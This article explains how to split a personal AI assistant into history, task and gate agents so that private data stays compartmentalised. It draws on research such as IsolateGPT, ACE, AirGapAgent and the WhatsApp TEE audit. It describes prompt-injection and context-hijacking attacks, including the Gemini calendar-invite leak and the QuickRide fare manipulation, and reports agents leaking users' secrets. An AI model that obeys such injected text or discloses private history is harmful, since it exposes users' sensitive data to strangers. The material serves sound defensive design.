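# Separating private context between cooperating AI agents

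## What a personal assistant knows and why one shared context is a risk

A personal AI assistant is a program, built around a language model, that does tasks for one person, such as answering mail, keeping a calendar, filling in forms and booking restaurant tables. To do these well, it uses that person's private history, which includes past conversations, saved memories and connected records such as mail and calendar. The same program also reads web pages written by strangers and sends messages to strangers. Separating private context means dividing the assistant into several cooperating agents, so that the one dealing with the outside world cannot read the private history. In the 1970s, computer scientists were already studying how to keep sensitive data from untrusted programs. Language models make this harder because they take in data and instructions as one stream of text.

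### How an agent's context window fills up

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about the goal, picks an action such as searching a calendar or opening a web page, receives the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, runs the tools and prepares the text for each round.

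That text is the context window, and it is all the model can read at that step. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, analyzed the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to see where the text comes from. The text includes the vendor's standing instructions, memory files that the harness loads at the start of a session, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools have returned. In their basic model, the context for the next round is the current context plus the output of the tools just run, so the context mostly grows. Unless the harness has trimmed it, a calendar entry fetched in step two is still there when the model writes to a restaurant in step nine.

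Each part of the context window has a role label. OpenAI uses five, from "system" at the top to "tool" at the bottom, and vendors train their models to give higher roles priority when instructions conflict. This priority comes only from training, and everything in the window can still influence every word the model writes. An instruction such as "never mention the medical appointments" is just more text in the same window.

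Saved memories can leak this way too. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) planted facts in the memory of Google's assistant Gemini, then prompted it to send emails. In 31.9% of cases, the email contained the fact they were looking for, though it had not come up in that session.

### Maya's dinner

Maya asks her assistant to book a dinner with a colleague. Her history shows that she has medical treatment every third Thursday and must avoid raw food. The assistant needs both facts to avoid booking a treatment day or a sushi counter. An assistant with one shared context does all its reasoning in a single window that holds her calendar, her old chats about the treatment and the restaurant's web page.

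In a divided assistant, a history agent is allowed to read Maya's private history. A task agent, which should not read it, finds the restaurant, writes to the colleague and makes the booking. A gate decides what may pass between them, and it can be another model, a conventional program, or Maya herself. The history agent turns her records into something like "Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday, and a kitchen that serves cooked dishes", the gate checks this message, and the task agent works from it.

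| Who | Needs to know | Has no need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant | A name, the number of guests, date and time; perhaps that one guest eats no raw food | Why she avoids it; which other dates she refused |
| The colleague | The dates on offer, then the place and time | Why a Thursday is missing; what Maya can eat |
| The booking agent (the task agent) | Dates it may offer, party size, part of town, price range, cooked dishes on the menu | The treatment and its rhythm; the mail and calendar entries behind the dates |

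Even the restaurant's short list can shrink. If the task agent picks a place with plenty of cooked dishes, nobody there has to hear about raw food at all. Small facts also add up: Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, give the example of a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and some later recommendations, each innocuous, which together reveal that a user is undergoing medical treatment. That is a reason to give the colleague the dates without the diet. (Judging which detail suits which recipient is the province of contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flows that fit the norms of the setting.)

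### Four ways her history can get out

An outsider can take the private information by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works on, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. In Maya's case, a restaurant's page might contain invisible text telling booking assistants to copy the guest's recent appointments into the "special requests" box.

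This has happened in a product with hundreds of millions of potential victims' calendars within reach.

[Correction: please delete the sentence just above. I had no source for its figure. The text continues here.]

Researchers at Miggo Security got Gemini to leak private calendar data, according to *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. That flaw has been fixed, but the general weakness to prompt injection remains. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a team that attacked 12 published defences against injection and related tricks, adjusting each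 attack until it worked. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still advised developers not to rely on detection alone.

An assistant can overshare even when nobody is attacking it. If a colleague asks why the user can't meet on Thursday, the assistant may mention the user's medical treatment, because that reason is in its context window and makes the reply polite and complete. Filters that look for malicious instructions can't prevent this, because the colleague's message contains none.

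History can also leak through a component with more access than its job requires. If the restaurant-search tool receives Maya's whole profile along with the query, the tool's operator has her medical details, even if the final message to the restaurant contains nothing private. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish attackers from "honest but curious" providers, who follow the protocol but still try to learn more than they should. They also point out that checks on the final answer miss earlier leaks in queries, tool arguments and messages between agents.

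Jarin and colleagues treat the company running the service as a possible adversary in its own right. They invented users with 83 personal attributes each and had them chat with five commercial assistants without asking for anything to be remembered. ChatGPT kept 80.7% of the attributes, including 91% of those about health, while Claude kept the fewest, 31.3%. The memory page that users can inspect showed about 20% less, on average, than the assistants had stored, and all five still disclosed some facts after the researchers deleted everything.

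Stored conversations can reach courts and police. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a judge upheld an order that OpenAI produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?*. The court had also ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete, according to the National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record*. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes how Anthropic's system flagged a Florida woman's Claude chats for human review, and the company then contacted the police. Splitting Maya's assistant in two does little to prevent such disclosures if one company runs both halves and stores what passes through them.

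### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Splitting private context between agents helps most against outside attackers. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content and the private data leaves through the external channel.

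Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Including "change state" extends the trifecta to harms other than theft, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three in the same context window should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

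Maya's undivided assistant has all three, since it reads restaurant pages, holds her history and sends messages. Meta's example of a travel assistant has the same problem. Meta lets it keep the private data but has it ask the user to confirm every reservation or payment. That works as long as the user reads what she is confirming, and Meta lists confirming without reading among the ways a compliant design can fail.

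The split gives the task agent [A] and [C] without [B]. If the restaurant's page contains an instruction to list the guest's appointments, the agent may well follow it, but its window contains only three possible dates and a preference for cooked food, so it can leak only what the gate let through. Separation does not stop a hijacked agent with [A] and [C] from acting, so it can still book the wrong table.

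Maya's mail and calendar are private, but other people wrote much of what is in them, as the Gemini invitation shows. The history agent therefore has both [A] and [B], so it must not have [C], and anything it sends out should go through the gate. The split fails if the task agent can send the history agent any question and get free text back. A malicious web page can then supply the question, the history agent can answer it, and the task agent can post the answer, so the two agents together have all three properties even though each has only two.

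### Older rules for untrusted programs

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs to examine when something goes wrong. They gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. They also warned that every mechanism shared between users is a potential path for information, which applies to a memory store that two agents share.

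Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app, whose developer can list its permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, and that the next request may call for different permissions. Maya's task agent needs no information about her treatment today, but if she asks it tomorrow to move the appointment, it will need the clinic's name and the date.

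Limiting access doesn't control what a program does with the data it is allowed to receive. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to a service, and asked how to stop the service from passing that data to the service's owner. The customer generally has no evidence of such a leak, unlike when the service returns bad results. The service could leak the data by writing it to a file, sending it in a message, or encoding it in the bill or in how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson proposed that a confined program keep no memory between calls, and that any untrusted program it calls also be confined.

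A task agent cannot meet that last condition, because nobody can confine a restaurant's website. The designer can still control how much private context the task agent receives.

This gives two separate aims, confidentiality towards outsiders and data minimisation. Confidentiality means that the restaurant, the colleague and any attacker do not get Maya's medical history. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires, and it applies among trusted components too. An undivided assistant that books the dinner without mentioning her health has kept her medical history confidential, but it has still loaded her treatment records into its context window, and perhaps into logs, for a task that needed only a few dates and a note about food. Salha-Galvan and Xu ask whether the system needs the information at all, as well as whether it protects it.

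They also want privacy and usefulness measured together, and Maya's dinner shows why. A task agent told only "cooked dishes" cannot know whether cured salmon is safe for her, so it has to ask. Each question it sends back through the gate is another chance for private information to leak.

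## Running the agents in separate compartments

A gate between Maya's two agents helps only if nothing can bypass it. Programs on one machine, or in one company's data centre, tend to share resources such as folders, logins and caches by default. If the task agent can reach any of these, it may be able to read her history without asking the history agent. The designer has to check each shared resource and give each agent its own copy or no access.

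### Seven things to separate

| Resource | What a shared copy would expose to the task agent |
|---|---|
| Context window | Everything the history agent has read so far, including the reasons behind the dates |
| Memory store | Facts saved in earlier sessions, even if nobody has mentioned them today |
| Files | Letters from the clinic, attachments, notes the assistant wrote for itself |
| Credentials | Whatever the account holds; with Maya's mail login, the agent can fetch the clinic's messages itself |
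| Network path | A direct route to her mail server, or to the history agent without passing the gate |
| Caches | Leftover text or results from the history agent's work, or hints about them from how fast a reply comes |
| Logs | A second copy of prompts, tool arguments and replies |

The context window is the easiest of these to separate, because the harness decides what goes into it, but the separation is also easy to undo. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session with a fresh window but carries knowledge across sessions in instruction files that the user writes and notes files that Claude writes for itself. This is useful in programming, but in a divided assistant, a notes file that both agents load would put information about Maya's treatment back into the task agent's window every session.

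The designer of a memory system has to decide what each store covers. Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant for a team's chat channels, keeps a separate store for each private channel, while all the public channels in a workspace share one. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* adds that Claude doesn't attach anything it learns in a channel to an individual user. If Maya explained her Thursdays in a public channel, the explanation could therefore resurface in another public channel.

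Credentials need particular care because many access tokens (strings that a program presents in place of a password) give access to a whole account. If the harness gives the task agent Maya's full mail token so that it can send one email to the colleague, the agent can also search her inbox. A token that permits only sending would prevent this, as would a small program that holds the token and sends the message for the agent.

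The two agents need different network access. The task agent has to reach the restaurant's website but needs no route to Maya's mail server. The history agent, which reads mail and invitations from other people, needs no route to the open web. Logs can also expose one agent's context to the other, which is easy to overlook because engineers keep logs for other reasons. If a debugging log records every prompt, and the task agent is allowed to read that log to find out why a booking failed, the task agent can also read the history agent's prompts.

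### Instructions and enforced boundaries

The simplest way to keep a file private from an agent is to tell the agent not to open it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps, does this by default. It keeps its memories as plain text files in a folder, including MEMORY.md, which holds long-term facts and decisions. The model's standing instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* are to load this file only in direct chats with its user and "Never load it in shared contexts", such as group chats. In an earlier wording, OpenClaw gave the reason that the file holds personal context.

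OpenClaw's software may enforce part of this rule without relying on the model. According to the template, the text that the software assembles at the start of a session can include MEMORY.md only in the main session. But an agent in a group chat could still open the file if it has a tool for reading files, and the only safeguard would then be the sentence in its instructions.

The rule also covers just one file. The template puts no such restriction on USER.md, which holds profile facts and preferences, or on the daily notes, which are raw logs and could easily mention Maya's treatment.

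OpenClaw users can record approvals and restrictions in memory files, but the documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs readers to approval settings and sandboxing for hard controls. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* limits each gateway, the process that runs the agents, to one person or a team whose members trust each other. By default, the session tools can access sessions across the whole gateway. For users who don't trust each other, the documentation recommends separate gateways and credentials, ideally with separate operating-system accounts or machines.

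An enforced boundary works without the model's cooperation. If the task agent runs under its own operating-system account and has no permission to read MEMORY.md, the operating system blocks the request even if someone has persuaded the model to make it. The designer can check this by trying to open the file from the task agent's account. An instruction is much harder to check, because a model that has obeyed it many times may still break it when someone phrases the request differently. Instructions still help prevent accidents when nobody is pushing the model to ignore them.

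### What the Model Context Protocol keeps from its servers

Many assistants reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The host is the application the user talks to, each server offers data or tools, and each client inside the host connects to exactly one server. One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history, sends each server only the context it needs, and controls any interaction between servers.

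In Maya's case, the restaurant server would receive a search for a table for two on Tuesday, and the calendar server would receive nothing about her restaurant search. The July 2026 version is also stateless, meaning each request is self-contained, although a server can still keep its own records of what it receives. These features address the problem of the restaurant-search tool getting her whole profile along with the query.

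The host has no internal compartments unless its developer builds them. It combines context from all the clients, so the model that reads the restaurant's reply may also have her calendar in its context window. The host also selects what to send each server, and if it puts her medical history in the search field, the message is still valid under the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to servers, but the host's developers have to implement this.

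A server can also respond to a request by requesting more input instead of returning a result. The client then forwards the server's question to the host's model or to the user, and repeats the original request with the answer attached. A server run by a restaurant might reasonably request a guest's dietary needs this way. It might also request the guest's other plans for the week, and whether those stay private depends on how the host handles the question.

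### One request through IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024; presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025) separates the models as well as the tools. The design is based on web browsers that run different sites in separate processes. A central hub deals with the user, and each app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with its own language model instance and memory. Conventional programs called operators carry all messages between the hub and the spokes, so no model in one compartment can write directly to a model in another.

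Maya's dinner would go through the system like this:

1. The hub's operator receives her request and passes it to the hub's planner, a language model that sees the request, earlier conversations and the descriptions of the available apps. The planner picks the booking app, with the calendar app as a helper.
2. The hub's memory module selects data that the booking app seems to need, such as Maya's name and phone number. The operator shows her the data and, if she agrees, starts a spoke for the booking app and hands everything over.
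3. The model in that spoke works out the steps and finds that it lacks the free dates. It cannot call the calendar app and does not know whether Maya has one. It sees only a general list of functions that apps can offer.
4. With Maya's permission, the spoke's operator asks the hub for a scheduling function. The hub returns the required format for the request and the answer, plus a temporary identifier that stands in for the other app's name.
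5. The booking spoke fills in the request. Maya approves it, and the hub forwards it to the calendar spoke, which checks the format before its model sees the content. The answer comes back through the hub, and she has to approve that too.
6. The booking spoke finishes the job, but it needs her explicit consent before any irreversible step, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Maya can grant lasting permissions to avoid some of these dialogs. A dialog includes a warning if a spoke asks for something outside the plan the hub made before any app ran. In the terms of a divided assistant, the hub is both the history agent and the gate, since it records her dealings with every app and decides what to offer each one.

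Wu and colleagues tested the design with 1,598 attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Most came from InjecAgent, a public set of prompt injection tests, and the team added 544 that target data in the system's own memory. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time on a matching system without isolation. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. Attempts to steal one app's data through another succeeded most often. Wu and colleagues' conference slides report a success rate for these of 34.4% without isolation and between 0% and 15.2% with it, depending on what the user approves. A user who ignores every warning therefore still gets some protection, but much less than one who heeds them.

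One IsolateGPT case study closely resembles Maya's problem and involves no attacker. A user gives a health app his name, contact details and medical history, which includes heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, then asks for a flight to Paris. The travel app's description requests "personal" information without specifying which kind. The system without isolation put his medical conditions into the flight booking. IsolateGPT's planner also tried to share them, but a permission dialog asked the user first, and he refused. The travel app then didn't have even his name, so he had to supply the details himself.

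Isolation did not reduce the system's ability to complete tasks. On tests in which several apps had to work together, the systems with and without isolation both got the final answer right 95% of the time. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time of about three quarters of all queries, but when apps had to collaborate, it raised the average from about 25 seconds to 49. These times don't include the user reading permission requests, because the system granted every permission automatically during the tests. In the sample of queries used to calculate costs, the isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run.

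### Making the plan before any app can influence it

*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, presented at the same conference a year later, demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT's published code. In that code, a language model in the hub reads each app's raw output to decide what to do next. The attacks used two taxi-fare apps, an honest one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide. In one attack, QuickRide returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the hub's model followed it. In another, an app returned a claim that criminals were using all fare calculators to distribute drugs, and the hub stopped with a vague error message. The third attack needed no app output, because QuickRide's description contained an instruction to the planner to leave MetroHail out.

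None of these attacks stole data, but they delivered a stranger's text to a model in the hub, the compartment that holds the system-wide memory. For Maya, a stranger's text should not reach that compartment.

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) fixes the plan before reading any untrusted text. A planner reads only the user's request, plus an optional trusted description of the setting, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The planner is not given a list of installed apps, so the program uses placeholders. Maya's might include a calendar reader, a restaurant finder and a booking tool. A second stage matches each placeholder with a real app, judging every pair separately so that one app's description cannot affect how another is judged. A checker then applies a form of information flow control, rejecting any plan that would send data to an app not cleared to receive it.

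Each app runs in its own container, a closed environment with only the privileges the app needs. The program uses the apps' outputs as values, and no model reads them to choose the next step. When the researchers repeated the fare attack, QuickRide's instruction to the hub caused a type error because it was not a price, and MetroHail's fare was unchanged.

Across 1,054 InjecAgent cases, ACE never ran an attacker's app. In 2,000 trials from a second benchmark, it ran one three times, each time because the app suited the user's task. Usefulness varied more. ACE used the expected app in about 84% of InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o, but only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. On harder tests that check the final answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored between 80% and 100%, with average times of 11 to 21 seconds. All these models are now old, and better ones should improve the usefulness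 scores, whereas the resistance to injected output comes mostly from the surrounding code.

This design makes ACE less flexible. It handles one request at a time, so Maya could not follow up with "make it half past seven". She would also have to state how sensitive each request is. If the restaurant turned out to take bookings only by phone, a plan that did not allow for this would fail. Li, Mallick and colleagues also cannot formally guarantee that their privacy checks catch everything, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

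### Fresh-context calls

A developer can get part of this protection without building a whole architecture. In a fresh-context call, the harness starts a specialist agent with only its standing instructions and a single string. The specialist sees no earlier conversation and no results from other agents. For Maya's dinner, the string would hold the possible evenings and the request for cooked dishes. IsolateGPT describes a similar private mode, in which a spoke starts without any prior context.

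A fresh context window helps only if nothing else brings the history back in. A harness that automatically loads a shared memory file lets it back in, and so does a search tool that covers old conversations.

The specialist's reply also needs care, because it goes into the caller's context window and may contain instructions from the restaurant's page, much like QuickRide's output. If the caller is the history agent, a stranger's text reaches the component that can read everything. It is safer to have a conventional program receive the reply and show Maya the proposed booking.

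Narrow views also create a safety risk. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that an agent seeing only part of a task may not recognise that the whole is harmful.

### Keeping the operator out with trusted hardware

Whoever controls the computers that run these compartments can normally look inside them. Trusted hardware is designed to prevent that. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the hypervisor (the software that starts and manages virtual machines) can run the machine but can't read its contents. The user's device must also verify what software is running inside, which it does through remote attestation. The hardware produces a signed report containing a measurement (a cryptographic checksum of the loaded code), and the device sends its data only if the measurement matches that of the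 expected software.

WhatsApp uses this approach for AI features such as message summaries. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta's servers cannot read them, but a large model needs the plain text. Meta therefore runs the model in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and Nvidia's confidential graphics chips. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of work examining the system before launch. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

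Several of the serious flaws would have let a phone accept a valid attestation from a system that an attacker could read. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of them (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area in which the code runs). The system loaded some configuration settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting to load extra code that, for instance, copied every message to another server. Meta now checks those settings strictly. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have used these tables to add a fake device with access to the protected memory, so Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies them.

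The other two concerned how the phone checked the server. The phone accepted the security patch level that the AMD firmware reported, although compromised firmware could report a false one. It now checks the level against a certificate signed by AMD. The attestation report also contained nothing to show that it was new, so someone who had broken into the system once could have saved the report and its keys, then used them indefinitely to pass off their own server as Meta's. Meta fixed this by including a random value from the phone's connection in every report.

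Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why for each. Some weaknesses go beyond individual bugs. Outside researchers still have difficulty rebuilding the virtual machine's software exactly, which they need to do to confirm what software a measurement represents. AMD's design also does not fully protect against someone with physical access to the hardware, so Meta had to add controls on which processors to trust. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation and deployment rather than to the basic idea, and expects other companies to repeat them.

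Some of the smaller findings involve resources that two agents might also share. Trail of Bits found that sensitive data could end up in logs on the user's phone, that the system did not mask the size of the model's output, and that turning text into tokens might leak information through a processor cache.

This hardware protects Maya's history from the company running the machines, but it does not separate her two agents. If both run in the same confidential virtual machine and can read the same files, a restaurant page that hijacks the task agent can get her history in plain text, because the encryption only keeps out software outside the virtual machine. The agents still need either separate accounts, credentials and memory stores within that machine, or a virtual machine each. With separate machines, the history agent could also require an attestation from the gate before releasing anything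 to it.

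## Deciding what another agent needs to know

Separate accounts and machines keep the task agent out of Maya's history, but something still has to choose what the history agent hands over. The booking may fail or Maya may have to answer many questions if it shares too little, but sharing too much leaks her information even without an attacker. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a study of agents on multi-step tasks, found that most leaks happened on steps where the agent completed its task but told the recipient more than the recipient was authorised to know.

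### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Sorting Maya's facts into secret and public ones doesn't work, because her clinic needs the treatment dates when she moves an appointment, while her colleague has no business seeing them. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, judges the flow of information instead of the fact. It describes each flow by five parameters:

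- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the condition of transfer (Nissenbaum's term is "transmission principle"), such as confidentiality or the subject's consent.

Changing any one of them can make a flow breach the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) applies this to testing agents by defining a privacy violation as a breach of those norms, so sending sensitive text is not in itself a violation.

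Maya is the subject of every flow in this table:

| Information | Sender and recipient | Type | Condition of transfer | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment every third Thursday | Clinic to Maya | Health | Medical confidentiality | Yes |
| Treatment every third Thursday | Assistant to clinic | Health | To move an appointment at her request | Yes |
| Treatment every third Thursday | Assistant to colleague | Health | None agreed | No |
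| Must avoid raw food | Assistant to restaurant | Diet | Only to prepare her meal, with no reason given | Yes |
| Must avoid raw food | Assistant to colleague | Diet | None agreed | Only if Maya wants to mention it |
| Free evenings | Assistant to colleague | Availability | To agree on a date | Yes |

The last column reflects ordinary social expectations, and some people would fill it in differently. Diet is a difficult case because avoiding raw food can hint at pregnancy or a weakened immune system. Maya's history also includes other people's information, such as emails from friends about their own health, and her consent doesn't cover it.

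### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Air Gap*, built these ideas into a design called AirGapAgent. It uses two language models, and the one that reads the user's data finishes its work before the other one talks to anybody. Maya's booking would go like this:

1. Maya states the task, which is to book a table for two at a particular restaurant. This fixes the setting. A general directive goes with it, such as to share only what the task requires.
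2. A model called the minimiser goes through her data field by field. For each field it decides whether the task justifies revealing it and gives a short reason, then it copies out the permitted fields.
3. A conversational model receives the task and the permitted fields, and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for something the conversational model doesn't have, the request goes to Maya, who can approve or refuse it.

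The minimiser does the work of both the history agent and the gate, and the conversational model is the task agent.

The order of the steps protects Maya. *U* is all of her data, *t* is the task and *q* is the restaurant's question. The minimiser *M* first produces a reduced set, *U*′ = *M*(*t*, *U*), and the conversational model *A* then answers with *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*′). The restaurant controls only *q*, which is not an input to the minimiser, so the answer can reveal at most what is in *U*′, however persuasive the question is. If the minimiser ran after the question arrived, the restaurant could try to persuade the model that reads all of Maya's data.

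Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an attack that uses this kind of argument, called context hijacking, in which the outside party invents circumstances that would make sharing reasonable. In their main example, the outside party interrupts a restaurant booking to claim that aliens have invaded and the agent must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. The researchers had a language model write such pretexts. A restaurant that wanted Maya's records might claim that a new hygiene rule requires the medical history of anyone who avoids raw food.

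They tried these on 20 invented people with 26 pieces of personal information each, across eight tasks that included booking a table. Protection is the share of inappropriate questions that failed to extract the information, and usefulness is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly. The comparison is with a single agent that had all the data in its context window and instructions to protect it. These are the results on a subset of clearer cases:

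| Model | Protection under attack, one agent | Protection under attack, split | Usefulness without attack, one agent | Usefulness without attack, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

When nobody was attacking, the single agents already protected 89% to 96% of what they should, and the split added two to seven percentage points. Nearly all of its value therefore comes from resisting manipulation. The split also makes the system somewhat less useful, because the minimiser sometimes withholds a field that the task needs.

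The scores are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024, and a current one may well reject the story about aliens. Gemini Ultra also had an advantage because it drafted the labels that defined which answers were appropriate, although the researchers checked them by hand. The limit on what the restaurant can extract still applies to newer models because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement during the conversation.

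That limit is only as good as the minimiser's choice of what to share. On the full set of tasks, with Gemini Ultra answering in its own words instead of picking from a list, protection under attack was 84.2% with the split and 31.3% without it. Some of the shortfall with the split came from fields the minimiser had let through unnecessarily, such as the user's name. A vague task, such as "help me with dinner" instead of "book a table for two at this restaurant", makes this problem much worse. When the researchers gave only a broad domain, such as "healthcare", in place of the actual task, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6% even without an attack. Protection barely fell for booking a table, but for restaurant recommendations it fell from 93.1% to 53.8%.

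Bagdasaryan and colleagues also assume that the user's own data is trustworthy, and they represent it as tidy fields such as a name or a peanut allergy. A malicious calendar invitation like the one in the Gemini attack could feed instructions to the minimiser, and then the order of the steps would no longer help. The design also doesn't protect the user from a pretext that reaches her as a request for approval, which she has to recognise herself.

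### Splitting the work between three agents

AirGapAgent has one model decide what to share. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits that decision into smaller jobs, on the theory that a single agent has too much to do at once. An extractor lists the events in a record, a checker sorts them into private and public, and an executor writes the outgoing message.

One test used 20 invented meetings. In each, three people discuss a secret about a fourth person, such as a surprise birthday party, along with news that everyone should hear. The fourth person joins later, and the system has to write a summary for all of them. A single GPT-4 agent leaked the secret 39% of the time and left out public information 10% of the time. With three agents, and a checker that passed on only public events, leaks fell to 2% and omissions rose to 23%.

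In that arrangement, however, the executor could still read the raw transcript, so the list of approved events served as a reminder but did not keep the secret out of its context window. When the researchers removed the transcript, GPT-4 left out public information 51% of the time and leaked private information 9% of the time. Llama 3 left out public information 91.5% of the time. The executor had been using the transcript to correct the checker's mistakes.

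Li, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment for a 2026 version of the paper, with newer models. GPT-4o did much better without the transcript:

| GPT-4o arrangement | Leaked the secret | Left out public information |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Three agents; executor gets all events, with private ones marked, and the transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% |
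| The same, without the transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Three agents; executor gets only public events and the transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| The same, without the transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% |

Only the arrangement in the bottom row is designed to keep the secret out of the executor's context window, and it still leaked 15% of the time. The executor never saw the transcript, so when a leak occurred, the checker had presumably passed the secret on as public. In every version, the extractor reads the raw record and the checker reads the events taken from it.

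One agent reasoning step by step produced the fewest leaks but left out a third of the public information. Giving the executor the secret with a warning label and no transcript produced the lowest combined rate of leaks and omissions, 17.5%. Neither result justifies giving Maya's treatment records to her task agent, because nobody in these meetings was trying to extract the secret. An agent that respects a warning label may ignore it when a restaurant's page contains instructions to do so.

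The three-agent design also worked on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which agents send emails and other messages. It raised GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's privacy scores by 15 to 19 percentage points with hardly any loss of helpfulness.

### Supervising an agent that can read everything

Another option is to leave the private history with the agent that talks to outsiders and have a second model supervise that agent. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in simulated message exchanges, where one agent asks another for both information it should share and information it should not.

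The simplest defence is a fixed privacy instruction in the agent's prompt. A guard is a separate model that reads each outgoing message and either allows or blocks it. An instructor is a separate model that acts earlier, writing specific advice for the agent's next step when new material arrives. If the colleague asked which evenings suit Maya and why she is never free on certain Thursdays, the instructor might advise the agent to give the dates and decline to explain the gaps. The guard, the instructor and the acting agent all read the full context, so none of these defences keeps the history from the agent that communicates with others.

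The table shows the share of private items that the agent protected. The strategic attackers used tactics that a search program had refined over many attempts, such as false urgency or a false claim that the owner had consented.

| Defence | Ordinary requests | Strategic attack | After training, new cases | After training, new strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 8.8% | – | – |
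| Fixed instruction | 48.1% | 11.8% | 85.1% | 55.1% |
| Guard | 47.0% | 19.6% | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| Instructor | 75.9% | 38.1% | 94.2% | 79.5% |

The researchers trained the guard and the instructor on conversations in which the agent had leaked something. They cut each conversation off just before the leak and rewarded the guard for a correct decision, or the instructor for advice that led to appropriate sharing. For the fixed instruction, they had a model study failures and then rewrite the prompt.

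When the guard blocked a message, it returned only an error, so an agent that had mixed dates with private details had no indication of what to remove. Sometimes the agent kept resending versions of the message until it gave up, and on new cases the trained guard let through only 69.0% of what the agent should have shared, compared with 80.6% with the instructor. A gate for Maya should therefore return the part of the message that can be shared, or at least identify what to remove. Before training, the guard also tended to reason that private data was fine to pass on if nobody had blocked it on its way in.

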